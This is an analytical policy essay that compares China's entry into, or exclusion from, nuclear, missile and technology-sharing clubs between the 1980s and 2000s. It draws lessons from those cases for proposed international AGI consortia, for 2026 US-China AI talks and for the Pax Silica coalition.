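Medeiros gives the United States most of the credit for changing China's nuclear and missile exports between 1980 and 2001. Washington offered trade and better relations, and threatened sanctions and public criticism. He argues that these tools worked only as far as three conditions inside China allowed. Chinese officials had to agree that the spread of a particular weapon was a danger worth preventing. The government needed the administrative capacity to control its exporters. It also had to value good relations with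 Washington more than what it wanted from Pakistan or Iran. He thinks the officials' agreement mattered most and capacity least, because a government that wants to control its exporters can learn how.

This theory best explains China's entry into the Zangger Committee in 1997. China had already accepted the nuclear norm by joining the NPT, its nuclear industry was small and centralised, and Washington was offering access to American reactors. All three conditions were unfavourable for missiles. Few Chinese strategists classed missiles with weapons of mass destruction, the aerospace industry was large and hard to supervise, and missile exports served China's ties with Pakistan. According to *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (Medeiros 2001), by 2001 China also implicitly linked its position on the missile regime to American plans to provide missile defences to Taiwan. Without American pressure,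 China would probably not have made the missile promises it did, but Chinese officials regarded them as concessions in a bargain and interpreted them narrowly.

Medeiros considers whether countries other than the United States also influenced China. Britain and France made IAEA membership a condition of nuclear trade in the 1980s too, though he says they were following the American lead. Israel reportedly pressed China to limit its missile sales in the Middle East, but he found too little evidence to judge the effect. Only the United States imposed sanctions on China over proliferation.

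The theory explains China's bid to join the missile regime less well. In a study completed in June 2002, Medeiros found that few Chinese policymakers accepted the regime as an international norm. Yet China sought membership the next year, and Washington was offering nothing comparable to the reactors. Better relations with the United States might explain this. But the theory includes several kinds of reward and penalty, and three conditions that can help or hinder them, so it can fit almost any outcome after the fact.

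Medeiros makes an exception for China's decision to join the NPT, which he says had little to do with specific American policies. China had long argued that the superpowers should reduce their arsenals first and that the treaty discriminated against developing countries. By the end of the 1980s, the superpowers were making progress on arms control and more developing countries supported the treaty.

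### Learning and status

In *Social States*, Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston examines what happened to Chinese diplomats once they took part in security institutions. He describes three processes: newcomers copy how others behave (mimicking), seek approval and avoid disgrace (social influence), and sometimes change their minds (persuasion). He argues that these processes led China to accept more constraining arms control commitments between 1980 and 2000.

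The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, one of his cases, shows how strong the pressure could be. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, describe how China became the only country still testing nuclear weapons after France stopped in January 1996. Japan had suspended grants to China, and Central Asian governments had protested tests near their borders. China stopped testing that July, citing in part appeals from countries without nuclear weapons, and signed the treaty despite its weapons scientists' deep reservations. Because Japan had suspended grants, this is not a pure case of social influence. Still, China accepted a limit on its own arsenal, which no supplier regime has asked of it.

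Johnston's account fits the Nuclear Suppliers Group best of the clubs. China spent years copying the group's lists and attending its briefings before it applied, and it had status to gain by joining. There is less evidence of persuasion, though, since China later sold reactors to Pakistan, which the group's rules should have prevented.

The account poorly explains China's response to the Hague Code of Conduct on missiles. From 2010 China abstained on resolutions supporting the Code, although this left it almost as isolated as it had been over nuclear testing. In *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, a review of the book, Olson (2012) says Johnston acknowledges a similar problem with China's refusal to sign the Ottawa Treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Olson also notes that much of the evidence comes from anonymous interviews conducted between 1996 and 2001, so it predates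 China's main dealings with the export control clubs.

Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, argues that progress came when Chinese leaders believed the United States and other nuclear powers were moving towards China's own ideas, not because China learned to think about arms control as Americans do. Her explanation fits the NPT decision well but the Nuclear Suppliers Group poorly, because the group kept its full-scope safeguards rule and China promised to adopt it.

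Status could also matter without any learning. Mukherjee's *Ascending Order* (2022) argues that rising powers tend to cooperate with institutions that have open membership and fair procedures, and that exclusion and unfairness often lead to conflict. He judges openness by how easily a newcomer can join an institution's leadership. The UN Security Council is closed in this sense, while the International Monetary Fund is more open because it ties votes to economic weight, according to LSE's *Q and A with Dr Rohan Mukherjee on Ascending Order* (2023). LSE's *Rising powers and their desire for status* says that a power may reject a club that will not treat it as an equal, or try to rewrite the club's rules.

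China's United Nations campaign for more inclusive export control groups looks like an attempt to rewrite the rules, though its timing suggests that China was responding more to newer technology controls than to its exclusion from the clubs. A review of *Ascending Order* also objects that Mukherjee treats each state as a single rational actor. This is a serious problem in the missile case, where Chinese diplomats made promises while powerful state companies kept exporting.

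### Money, targets and the members' consent

Simpler explanations do about as well as these theories, and each has an equally clear failure.

Commercial interest fits China's decision to join the Zangger Committee in 1997, which moved it closer to buying American reactors without giving up its sale to Pakistan. Medeiros's theory, which emphasizes American diplomacy, also fits this decision best, so we cannot tell from this case whether the diplomacy or the reactors mattered more. Commercial interest does not explain why China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. By then China already had legal access to American reactors, and the group's rules threatened future sales to Pakistan, its best customer.

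Another possible explanation, that China avoids groups that treat it as a target, fits only some of the cases. Wassenaar is the best example, because it replaced CoCom and because Washington wanted to use export controls to slow China's military growth. But the missile regime's founders had also wanted to keep their technology from China, and China applied anyway. China also stayed out of the Australia Group, even though that group focused mostly on other countries.

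Members' consent comes closest to explaining which clubs China joined. China asked to join the nuclear groups and ITER, and their members agreed. It also asked to join the missile regime and expressed interest in the space station, but got into neither. This explanation is partly true by definition, since a candidate cannot enter a club whose members refuse it. It also doesn't explain when China chose to apply. For example, China put off applying to the Nuclear Suppliers Group for years while it was arranging reactor sales to Pakistan.

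China would therefore join a club only if it thought the benefits of membership outweighed the drawbacks and the members thought it was worth admitting. What the group does with its technology affects both decisions.

### Withholding compared with building

An export control club works only if the important suppliers take part. If its members refuse to sell a missile engine and an outsider sells the same one, the members lose the sale and the buyer still gets the engine, so they have good reason to want the outsider to join. The outsider may lose little overall by joining, since it gives up some sales but gains a veto and some standing.

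Members of a capability-pooling project would usually lose something by admitting a rival, because they would no longer be the only ones with the product. Keeping the rival out denies it the product, at least until it builds its own.

An example with invented numbers shows how the same state could join one group and compete with the other. Suppose an export club gives up sales worth 2 to stop a dangerous weapons programme. Stopping the programme is worth 10 to the members and 3 to a rival state, but the programme stops only if nobody sells to it. The rival can stay out and earn 4 from selling, or join, stop selling and get a club seat worth 2.

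The same members are also building a machine. Over its lifetime, the machine is worth 20 to them if only they have one and 12 if the rival has one too. The rival could contribute 3 and share the machine, which would be worth 16 to the rival. If the members refuse, the rival can spend 5 on its own version, which will be ready halfway through the lifetime of the members' machine.

| What happens | Members' payoff | Rival's payoff |
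|---|---|---|
| Export club: rival stays out and sells | −2 | 4 |
| Export club: rival joins and stops selling | 8 | 5 |
| Machine: members admit the rival | 15 | 13 |
| Machine: members refuse, rival builds its own | 16 | 3 |
| Machine: members refuse, rival builds nothing | 20 | 0 |

The rival joins the export club because its payoff is 5 if it joins and 4 if it stays out, and the members welcome it. It would also like to share the machine, but the members refuse because they expect a payoff of 16 without the rival and 15 with it. The rival then builds its own machine, which gives it a payoff of 3 instead of nothing.

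The members benefit from refusing only because the rival needs time to catch up. If the rival could finish its machine a quarter of the way through the period, refusing would be worth 14 to the members, and they would gain more by taking its money. Keeping a rival out is therefore least useful in a field where it already has a strong programme.

### Two cases that do not fit

The simplest version of the argument predicts that the missile regime would have admitted China and ITER would have refused it. The opposite happened.

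Changing the example shows why the missile regime might refuse. Suppose selling to the dangerous buyer is worth 7 to the rival instead of 4, because the buyer is also an ally. Joining and stopping is still worth only 5, so the rival would rather sell. It might join and keep selling, but then the members would gain nothing and would have given it a veto. The missile regime's members feared roughly this, because Chinese firms were still supplying Iran during the membership talks. The Nuclear Suppliers Group faced a similar risk over Pakistan, but the problem seemed confined to one customer and one more reactor.

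ITER differs from the machine in the example because its members gave up little by letting China in. A commercial fusion plant was decades away, China already had its own fusion programme, and the project was short of money. If sharing the machine in the example had reduced its value to the members only from 20 to 18, a contribution of 3 would have left them with 21, compared with 20 if they had kept the machine to themselves.

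In Galileo, Europe offered China a role in the civilian signal but kept back the encrypted one, whose value depended on restricting access. Galileo fits the structural argument better than either of the other joint projects. China was also kept out of the space station, as the argument implies, but the reasons on record are its human rights record, its anti-satellite weapons test and its spying. There is little sign that the United States was mainly protecting its exclusive possession of a space station.

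Wassenaar is harder to classify because it is a restraint regime that some members also use to preserve a military lead over China. Admitting China would have helped those members restrain sales to third countries, but it would also have given China a veto over controls on technology they wanted to keep from it. Australia Group members had less to gain from admitting China than the argument implies, because China was already adopting most of their control list.

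The distinction between withholding and building is therefore a useful starting point but a poor predictor on its own. It matches the broad outcome for the two nuclear groups and the space station, and partly matches the outcome for Galileo. It predicts better when combined with estimates of how much the rival would give up and how much exclusivity the members would lose. But those estimates are mostly guesses made after the outcome was known, so the improved version is hard to prove wrong.

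### What eight cases can support

Eight cases are too few to distinguish between this many explanations, and the cases are not independent. The United States, Japan and many European countries belong to most of these groups, so if they distrusted China in one, they were likely to distrust it in another. China could also decide not to apply to one group because another had refused it, as it may have done with Wassenaar.

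Most of the important decisions also came in 2003 and 2004, when China's relations with Washington were fairly good. Medeiros noted in 2002 that, after the 11 September 2001 attacks, senior leaders on both sides increasingly wanted to cooperate on nonproliferation.

The nuclear group admitted China only months before the missile regime put off admitting it, so a change in China's leadership or a collapse in relations cannot explain the different results. But because the cases are so close together in time, they provide little evidence of what either side would do in a period of open rivalry.

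Nobody knows what China would have done if the missile regime had admitted it or the nuclear group had refused it. The best available evidence is a comparison of the two, but membership was not the only difference, because China's missile industry also had more customers, more independent companies and a worse record than its nuclear industry. Nor does anyone know how large BeiDou and Tiangong would have been, or how soon China would have finished them, if it had been a full partner in joint projects with other countries.

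The surviving evidence also probably makes American pressure look more important than it was, and arguments inside the Chinese government look less important than they were. American officials testified in public and described their negotiations in detail, while China kept most of its internal debates secret. Medeiros and Johnston both relied partly on interviews with people they could not name, which other researchers cannot easily check.

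## What the record suggests for an AGI consortium

Most plans for an AGI consortium would have its members build powerful AI together and keep it from others. China might agree to keep it from others but refuse the joint work, or the members might offer China only one of the two.

### Three proposals

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose the strictest version. One highly secure facility would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Every signatory would ban training runs outside it above a suggested limit of 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used in training, and would make cloud companies enforce the ban. Signatories would also deny AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that did not sign or did not comply.

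Inside the facility, researchers would begin with narrow systems for scientific problems such as curing cancer. They would share the results with all members after checking they were safe, and only later move on to general-purpose AI. The ban makes this caution possible. *Taking control* (2023), a related paper, explains that a cap on everyone else's computing would let the facility do its research without getting caught in a race.

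Hausenloy and his co-authors suggest that the United States and China could jointly champion the project, and want an early, credible promise that all other countries can take part. They mention Singapore as a possible site because it has strong relations with both countries. They do not discuss whether governments would agree to the ban.

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes leaving AI development to private companies, not a joint laboratory, while governments make three commitments. They would regulate the most advanced systems at home to a common safety standard, share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undermining the first two commitments. To stop non-members, they could withhold chips, cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it).

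O'Keefe writes that the group might at first look like a modern CoCom, an unfortunate comparison if the members ever want China to join. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, but most states willing to accept the whole package could join. O'Keefe leaves open whether that includes non-democracies. He notes that China has shown some openness to preventing an AI catastrophe and is trying to build a chip industry that foreign controls cannot restrict.

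The most detailed plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. It is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite communications system. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies to develop AGI, pay for much larger training runs than the companies could otherwise afford, and take a share of the profits.

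Members would need the project's permission to train a model above 10^27 FLOP outside it. A non-member that kept to the same limit and did not attack members would be "in good standing" and would receive restricted access to the project's models, some of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would exclude all other countries from AI-related trade.

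Forethought's plan would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse to allow that. The plan also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Forethought says the specifics in this working note are probably wrong in many places, but they are concrete enough to compare with the earlier cases.

| Proposal | Restraint part | Pooling part | China's place |
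|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | No training above 10^24 FLOP elsewhere, no chips for countries that stay out | One research facility, with results shared after vetting | Possible joint sponsor |
| Chips for Peace | Common safety rules, controls on chips, cloud computing and dangerous weights | Shared benefits, but no joint development | Left open |
| Intelsat for AGI | No unapproved training above 10^27 FLOP, no AI trade for countries that break the limit | Joint funding, ownership and profits | Invited as a non-founder |

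### Talks and a coalition in 2026

No government has adopted any of these plans. But in 2026 the United States opened talks with China about AI risks and also expanded a coalition meant to compete with China.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work out a protocol, particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". In Washington in September, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold the next round of talks in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The White House said both leaders had settled on "super intelligence" as the name for the subject, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports, but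 China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

The talks have a narrow purpose. In a November speech quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect technological cooperation or comprehensive rules. One of them, Paul Triolo, pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one warns the other.

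Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that a human must be involved in any decision to launch a major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If accurate, this goes beyond Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. The Chinese account is vaguer. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Disputes over chips and export controls remained open, and the two expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

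The US State Department launched the coalition, called Pax Silica, in December 2025 to compete with China over the supply chains behind AI, as Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) explains. By the summer of 2026 it had 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Its architect, the State Department official Jacob Helberg, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that it was part of winning "the AI race", and accused opponents of using supply chains for political coercion.

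On 15 November, ten Pax Silica countries signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The text does not name China, but defines sensitive technology by the harm that "hostile actors" could do with it (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). The signers plan working groups on AI security, supply chains and other subjects. The declaration and working groups do not amount to a joint AGI project, but at least seven of the nine founders in Forethought's plan already belong to Pax Silica.

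China's Foreign Ministry replied the next day that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not form "exclusive groupings". China makes a similar argument about export control clubs at the United Nations. Its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization could serve as a rival venue. In June the Chinese press had made a different argument to Europeans. Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, quotes a Shanghai professor who warned that the EU would become more dependent on American technology. France had made a similar complaint.

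China reacted more sharply to the new American rule on chips in foreign data centres, which came out at almost the same time. *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry promised "necessary measures" in response. The rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to companies in five countries, including Singapore, which had just signed the San Francisco declaration. Joining the coalition evidently did not exempt Singapore from American controls, and it made Singapore a less neutral site than Hausenloy and his co-authors had imagined.

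The coalition has not divided the world into two camps, though. Kazakhstan sponsored China's first UN resolution against undue export restrictions but was due to join Pax Silica in June.

### Why China might take part

China's experience with the Nuclear Suppliers Group is the best reason to think it might accept a consortium's safety rules. Before joining, China adopted the group's published lists in a bargain that gave it access to American reactors. A consortium could offer a similar bargain by publishing its standards for testing models, securing weights and reporting incidents, and stating what a country would gain by adopting them.

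Both governments also worry about third parties, the problem the nuclear group was set up to address. Neither wants a criminal group to obtain a model that can hack into hospitals or power grids. Chinese leaders can see the value of limiting the spread of such models without trusting the United States.

China is also developing the laws it would need. Its October 2026 proposals would require a licence to export the weights of any model trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. If China can enforce that rule, it could enforce a similar one agreed with other countries. The proposals may well be meant to protect Chinese companies' technology rather than to improve safety, but China's early nuclear export rules also came from mixed motives, and the group's members accepted them.

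Openly published models would probably be the hard case, since anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. China's proposals would still allow open publication. A common rule against publishing the weights of dangerous models would restrict what Chinese companies are now free to do, much as the full-scope safeguards rule restricted reactor sales to Pakistan. China's response to a request for such a rule would show more about its intentions than another statement on human control.

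### Why China might refuse

A consortium would be much less attractive to China if its main purpose were to stay ahead of China. Forethought wants the project to be "decisively ahead of other competition" so that it has time to stop and fix a dangerous system, which a developer only a month ahead may feel it cannot do. But China is the most obvious competitor it would have to stay ahead of. Bessent named China directly in November, when he said that American companies' lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

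The likely founders would make this worse, because they include the governments that imposed the chip controls. If those governments invited China to accept limits on its own AI, Chinese officials could reasonably see the invitation as an extension of those controls.

Forethought's offer to China resembles Galileo more than ITER. China could buy shares, receive profits and use the models, but only the founders would hold the pieces of the encrypted weights and the switches that could shut down the data centres. Europe similarly kept Galileo's encrypted signal for itself.

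A country that stayed out would have to give up far more to be in good standing than it would by following a control list. China could have joined the missile regime and kept all its missiles. Under the AGI plans, it would have to halt its largest training runs while an American-led project continued with bigger ones.

China signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as one of the five recognised nuclear powers, so it could keep the weapons that the treaty requires most countries to forgo. A consortium that reserved AGI for its founders would put China in the position of India, which refused to sign the treaty.

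The test ban treaty that China signed in 1996 is a better precedent for a training limit than any export control club, because it applied to the other nuclear powers as well as China. It suggests that China would be more likely to accept a limit that also bound the consortium's own project.

Intelsat is a weak precedent for supporters of an allied project who might argue that Chinese participation is unnecessary. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and in 1971 set up a rival, Intersputnik, which remained tiny, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). But the Soviet Union was well behind in communications satellites and mostly needed them for calls inside its own territory. China is much closer behind in AI. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

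The sceptical case is therefore strong on joint development and on a training limit that exempts the allies, but weaker on rules for reporting incidents, testing models and securing dangerous weights. China would give up less by accepting those rules, and the two governments have already begun to discuss some of them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

In 1997 China wanted American reactors, which were better than those it could then build. In AI, Chinese companies already train advanced models, so access to foreign ones is worth less to China. Chips are a better inducement, but their appeal may also be declining. Members of Forethought's project could buy chips such as Nvidia's H100 "or better". By November 2026 China could buy the H200, an improved H100, under American licences. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to develop their own chips.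 He added that the companies were probably many years behind. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, the most advanced chips could still be worth a good deal to China.

Software is also harder to put on a control list than a reactor or a fermenter. A fermenter can be listed by its volume, which doesn't change, but the same amount of computing produces a more capable model as training methods improve. Wassenaar's members can take three years to add one item to their list. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability each year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take an eighth of that after three years, well below a limit set at 10^27.

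Hausenloy and his co-authors recognise the problem and would lower their limit over time. A fixed limit soon becomes too high in some respects and too low in others. Their 2023 limit is a hundredth of the level at which China now proposes to classify a model as very large, so enforcing it today would ban work that companies in several countries do routinely.

A mistake would also be harder to contain. Inspectors can visit the Chashma reactors for as long as they run, and the reactors' operators need fuel and spare parts. A thief can copy a model's weights in hours, and the owner cannot take the copies back. O'Keefe warns that nuclear inspection took decades to develop and that nobody yet knows how well similar checks on AI chips would work. Members of an AI agreement might therefore know less about one another's compliance than the nuclear group knew about China's.

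There may also be too little time to negotiate a consortium. China joined the nuclear group nine years after the first American suggestion that it do so, and ITER's members signed their treaty almost four years after China joined the talks. If AGI arrives within five years, a similar process could finish too late to matter.

Intelsat's founders saved time by signing an interim agreement first and leaving the harder questions for later. They signed it two years after the American law that began the process. The interim terms gave the United States about 60 percent of the votes, but the permanent terms, in force from 1973, capped its share at 40 percent. The Europeans accepted a weak position at first because they expected to bargain from a stronger one later.

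A promise to renegotiate would be worth much less to China than it was to the Europeans. Forethought's draft treaty allows the permanent terms to wait until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. By then the members might have such an advantage that China's consent no longer mattered.

### Design choices and their costs

The members could let outsiders follow the safety rules without joining, as the missile regime does. China could do this quickly because it could change its own regulations without anyone's approval, and its officials would not have to be seen joining an American-led group. Adherents to the missile regime get little in return, whereas good standing under Forethought's proposal comes with profits and access to models.

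When a country adheres to a group's rules without joining, the members can't be sure what it is really doing, and it may not keep its rules up to date. An outdated fermenter threshold is a modest problem, but an outdated training limit might miss the most dangerous models altogether. To prevent this, the consortium's members would have to make the benefits of adherence depend on regular updates and some form of inspection. China would then have most of the duties of membership without a vote, which is why countries already dislike the missile regime's version of adherence.

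Observer status would let Chinese officials attend some of the meetings. They could show the members which rules China found unacceptable, as China did when it asked about existing contracts before joining the nuclear group. But the members would have to hold sensitive discussions without the observers, who would otherwise learn which threats the members feared most and which tests their models failed. Observers who see only routine business may conclude that the status is worthless.

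If the members wanted China to join eventually, they would need entry criteria it could meet, rather than a general demand for better enforcement like the one it faced in the missile talks. An AI consortium could require a law on large training runs, a working incident reporting system and a successful outside inspection of named data centres, all of which a third party could check.

Clear criteria would also bind the existing members, who might have to admit a country they still distrusted. Forethought's plan would partly bind them by requiring a two-thirds majority to exclude a candidate that is willing to invest and follow the rules, whereas one objection is enough in the supplier regimes. American politicians would probably resist any rule under which the United States could not refuse China by itself. The members would also need a way to expel a country that cheated after joining, which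 O'Keefe's plan includes and the Wassenaar Arrangement lacks.

Work already under way when a country joined would need special terms. A grandfather clause like the nuclear group's might allow a Chinese company to finish a training run it had started before China joined. The company could then describe its next model as part of the same programme, as China did with its later reactors at Chashma. To prevent this, members could list each permitted run by data centre, total computing and end date, and state that the exemption covered nothing else.

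Such a list would force China to reveal its companies' plans, and the other members would presumably have to reveal theirs. It would also encourage companies to start large training runs before the deadline. The biggest drawback is that a single exempted run might produce AGI, whereas the nuclear group could tolerate one more inspected reactor in Pakistan.

Consensus voting raises a similar difficulty, because a new member could obstruct the others, as Russia has in Wassenaar, and an existing member could keep China out. India belongs to Pax Silica, so if a consortium grew out of that coalition and kept the consensus rule, India would have a veto over China's entry, as it does in the missile regime.

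Weighted voting avoids this, but it would leave China with very little power. In Forethought's plan, the United States holds 52 percent of the shares and the other eight founders together hold 15 percent. Countries in good standing receive 10 percent, and later members can buy the remaining 23 percent. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

Suppose every share carried a vote, China bought the whole 23 percent, and all the countries in good standing sided with it. Together they would have 33 percent, just short of the third needed to block a decision. The United States and the other founders would have 67 percent, just enough to pass it. China would need the support of at least one founder to block a decision, which the United States could do alone.

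China has a veto in both the nuclear group and ITER, where it pays only about 9 percent of construction. It seems unlikely to pay for 23 percent of a more important project without getting a veto. The members could require unanimity for a few questions, such as cost shares, and settle technical limits by supermajority, but they would then argue over which questions were technical. The training limit, for example, looks like an engineering figure but would also determine how far China could develop its own AI.

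The last choice is whether to put the safety rules and the joint development in separate organisations. China could belong to a safety body that dealt with incidents, testing and dangerous weights, while the allies ran the development project without China. The US-China dialogue could grow into such a body, since it already covers incidents and testing but not joint development. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest something similar within MAGIC, with many countries taking part in the ban and only a few in the most advanced research.

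This arrangement fits China's record best, because it requires restraint that China might accept and does not depend on sharing the technology the allies most want to keep. But China would have little reason to obey the safety body if the allied project did not have to. The allies would therefore need to report their incidents to it, submit their models for testing and let it limit their training runs. China would learn something about their progress, and their lead might shrink while they waited for approval.

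Safety research may also be hard to separate from research that makes models more powerful. Hausenloy and his co-authors warn that a method for getting the same ability from a smaller, safer model could make the largest models much more powerful if other developers applied it to them. The allies might therefore want to withhold some of the safety research that would make the consortium worth joining.
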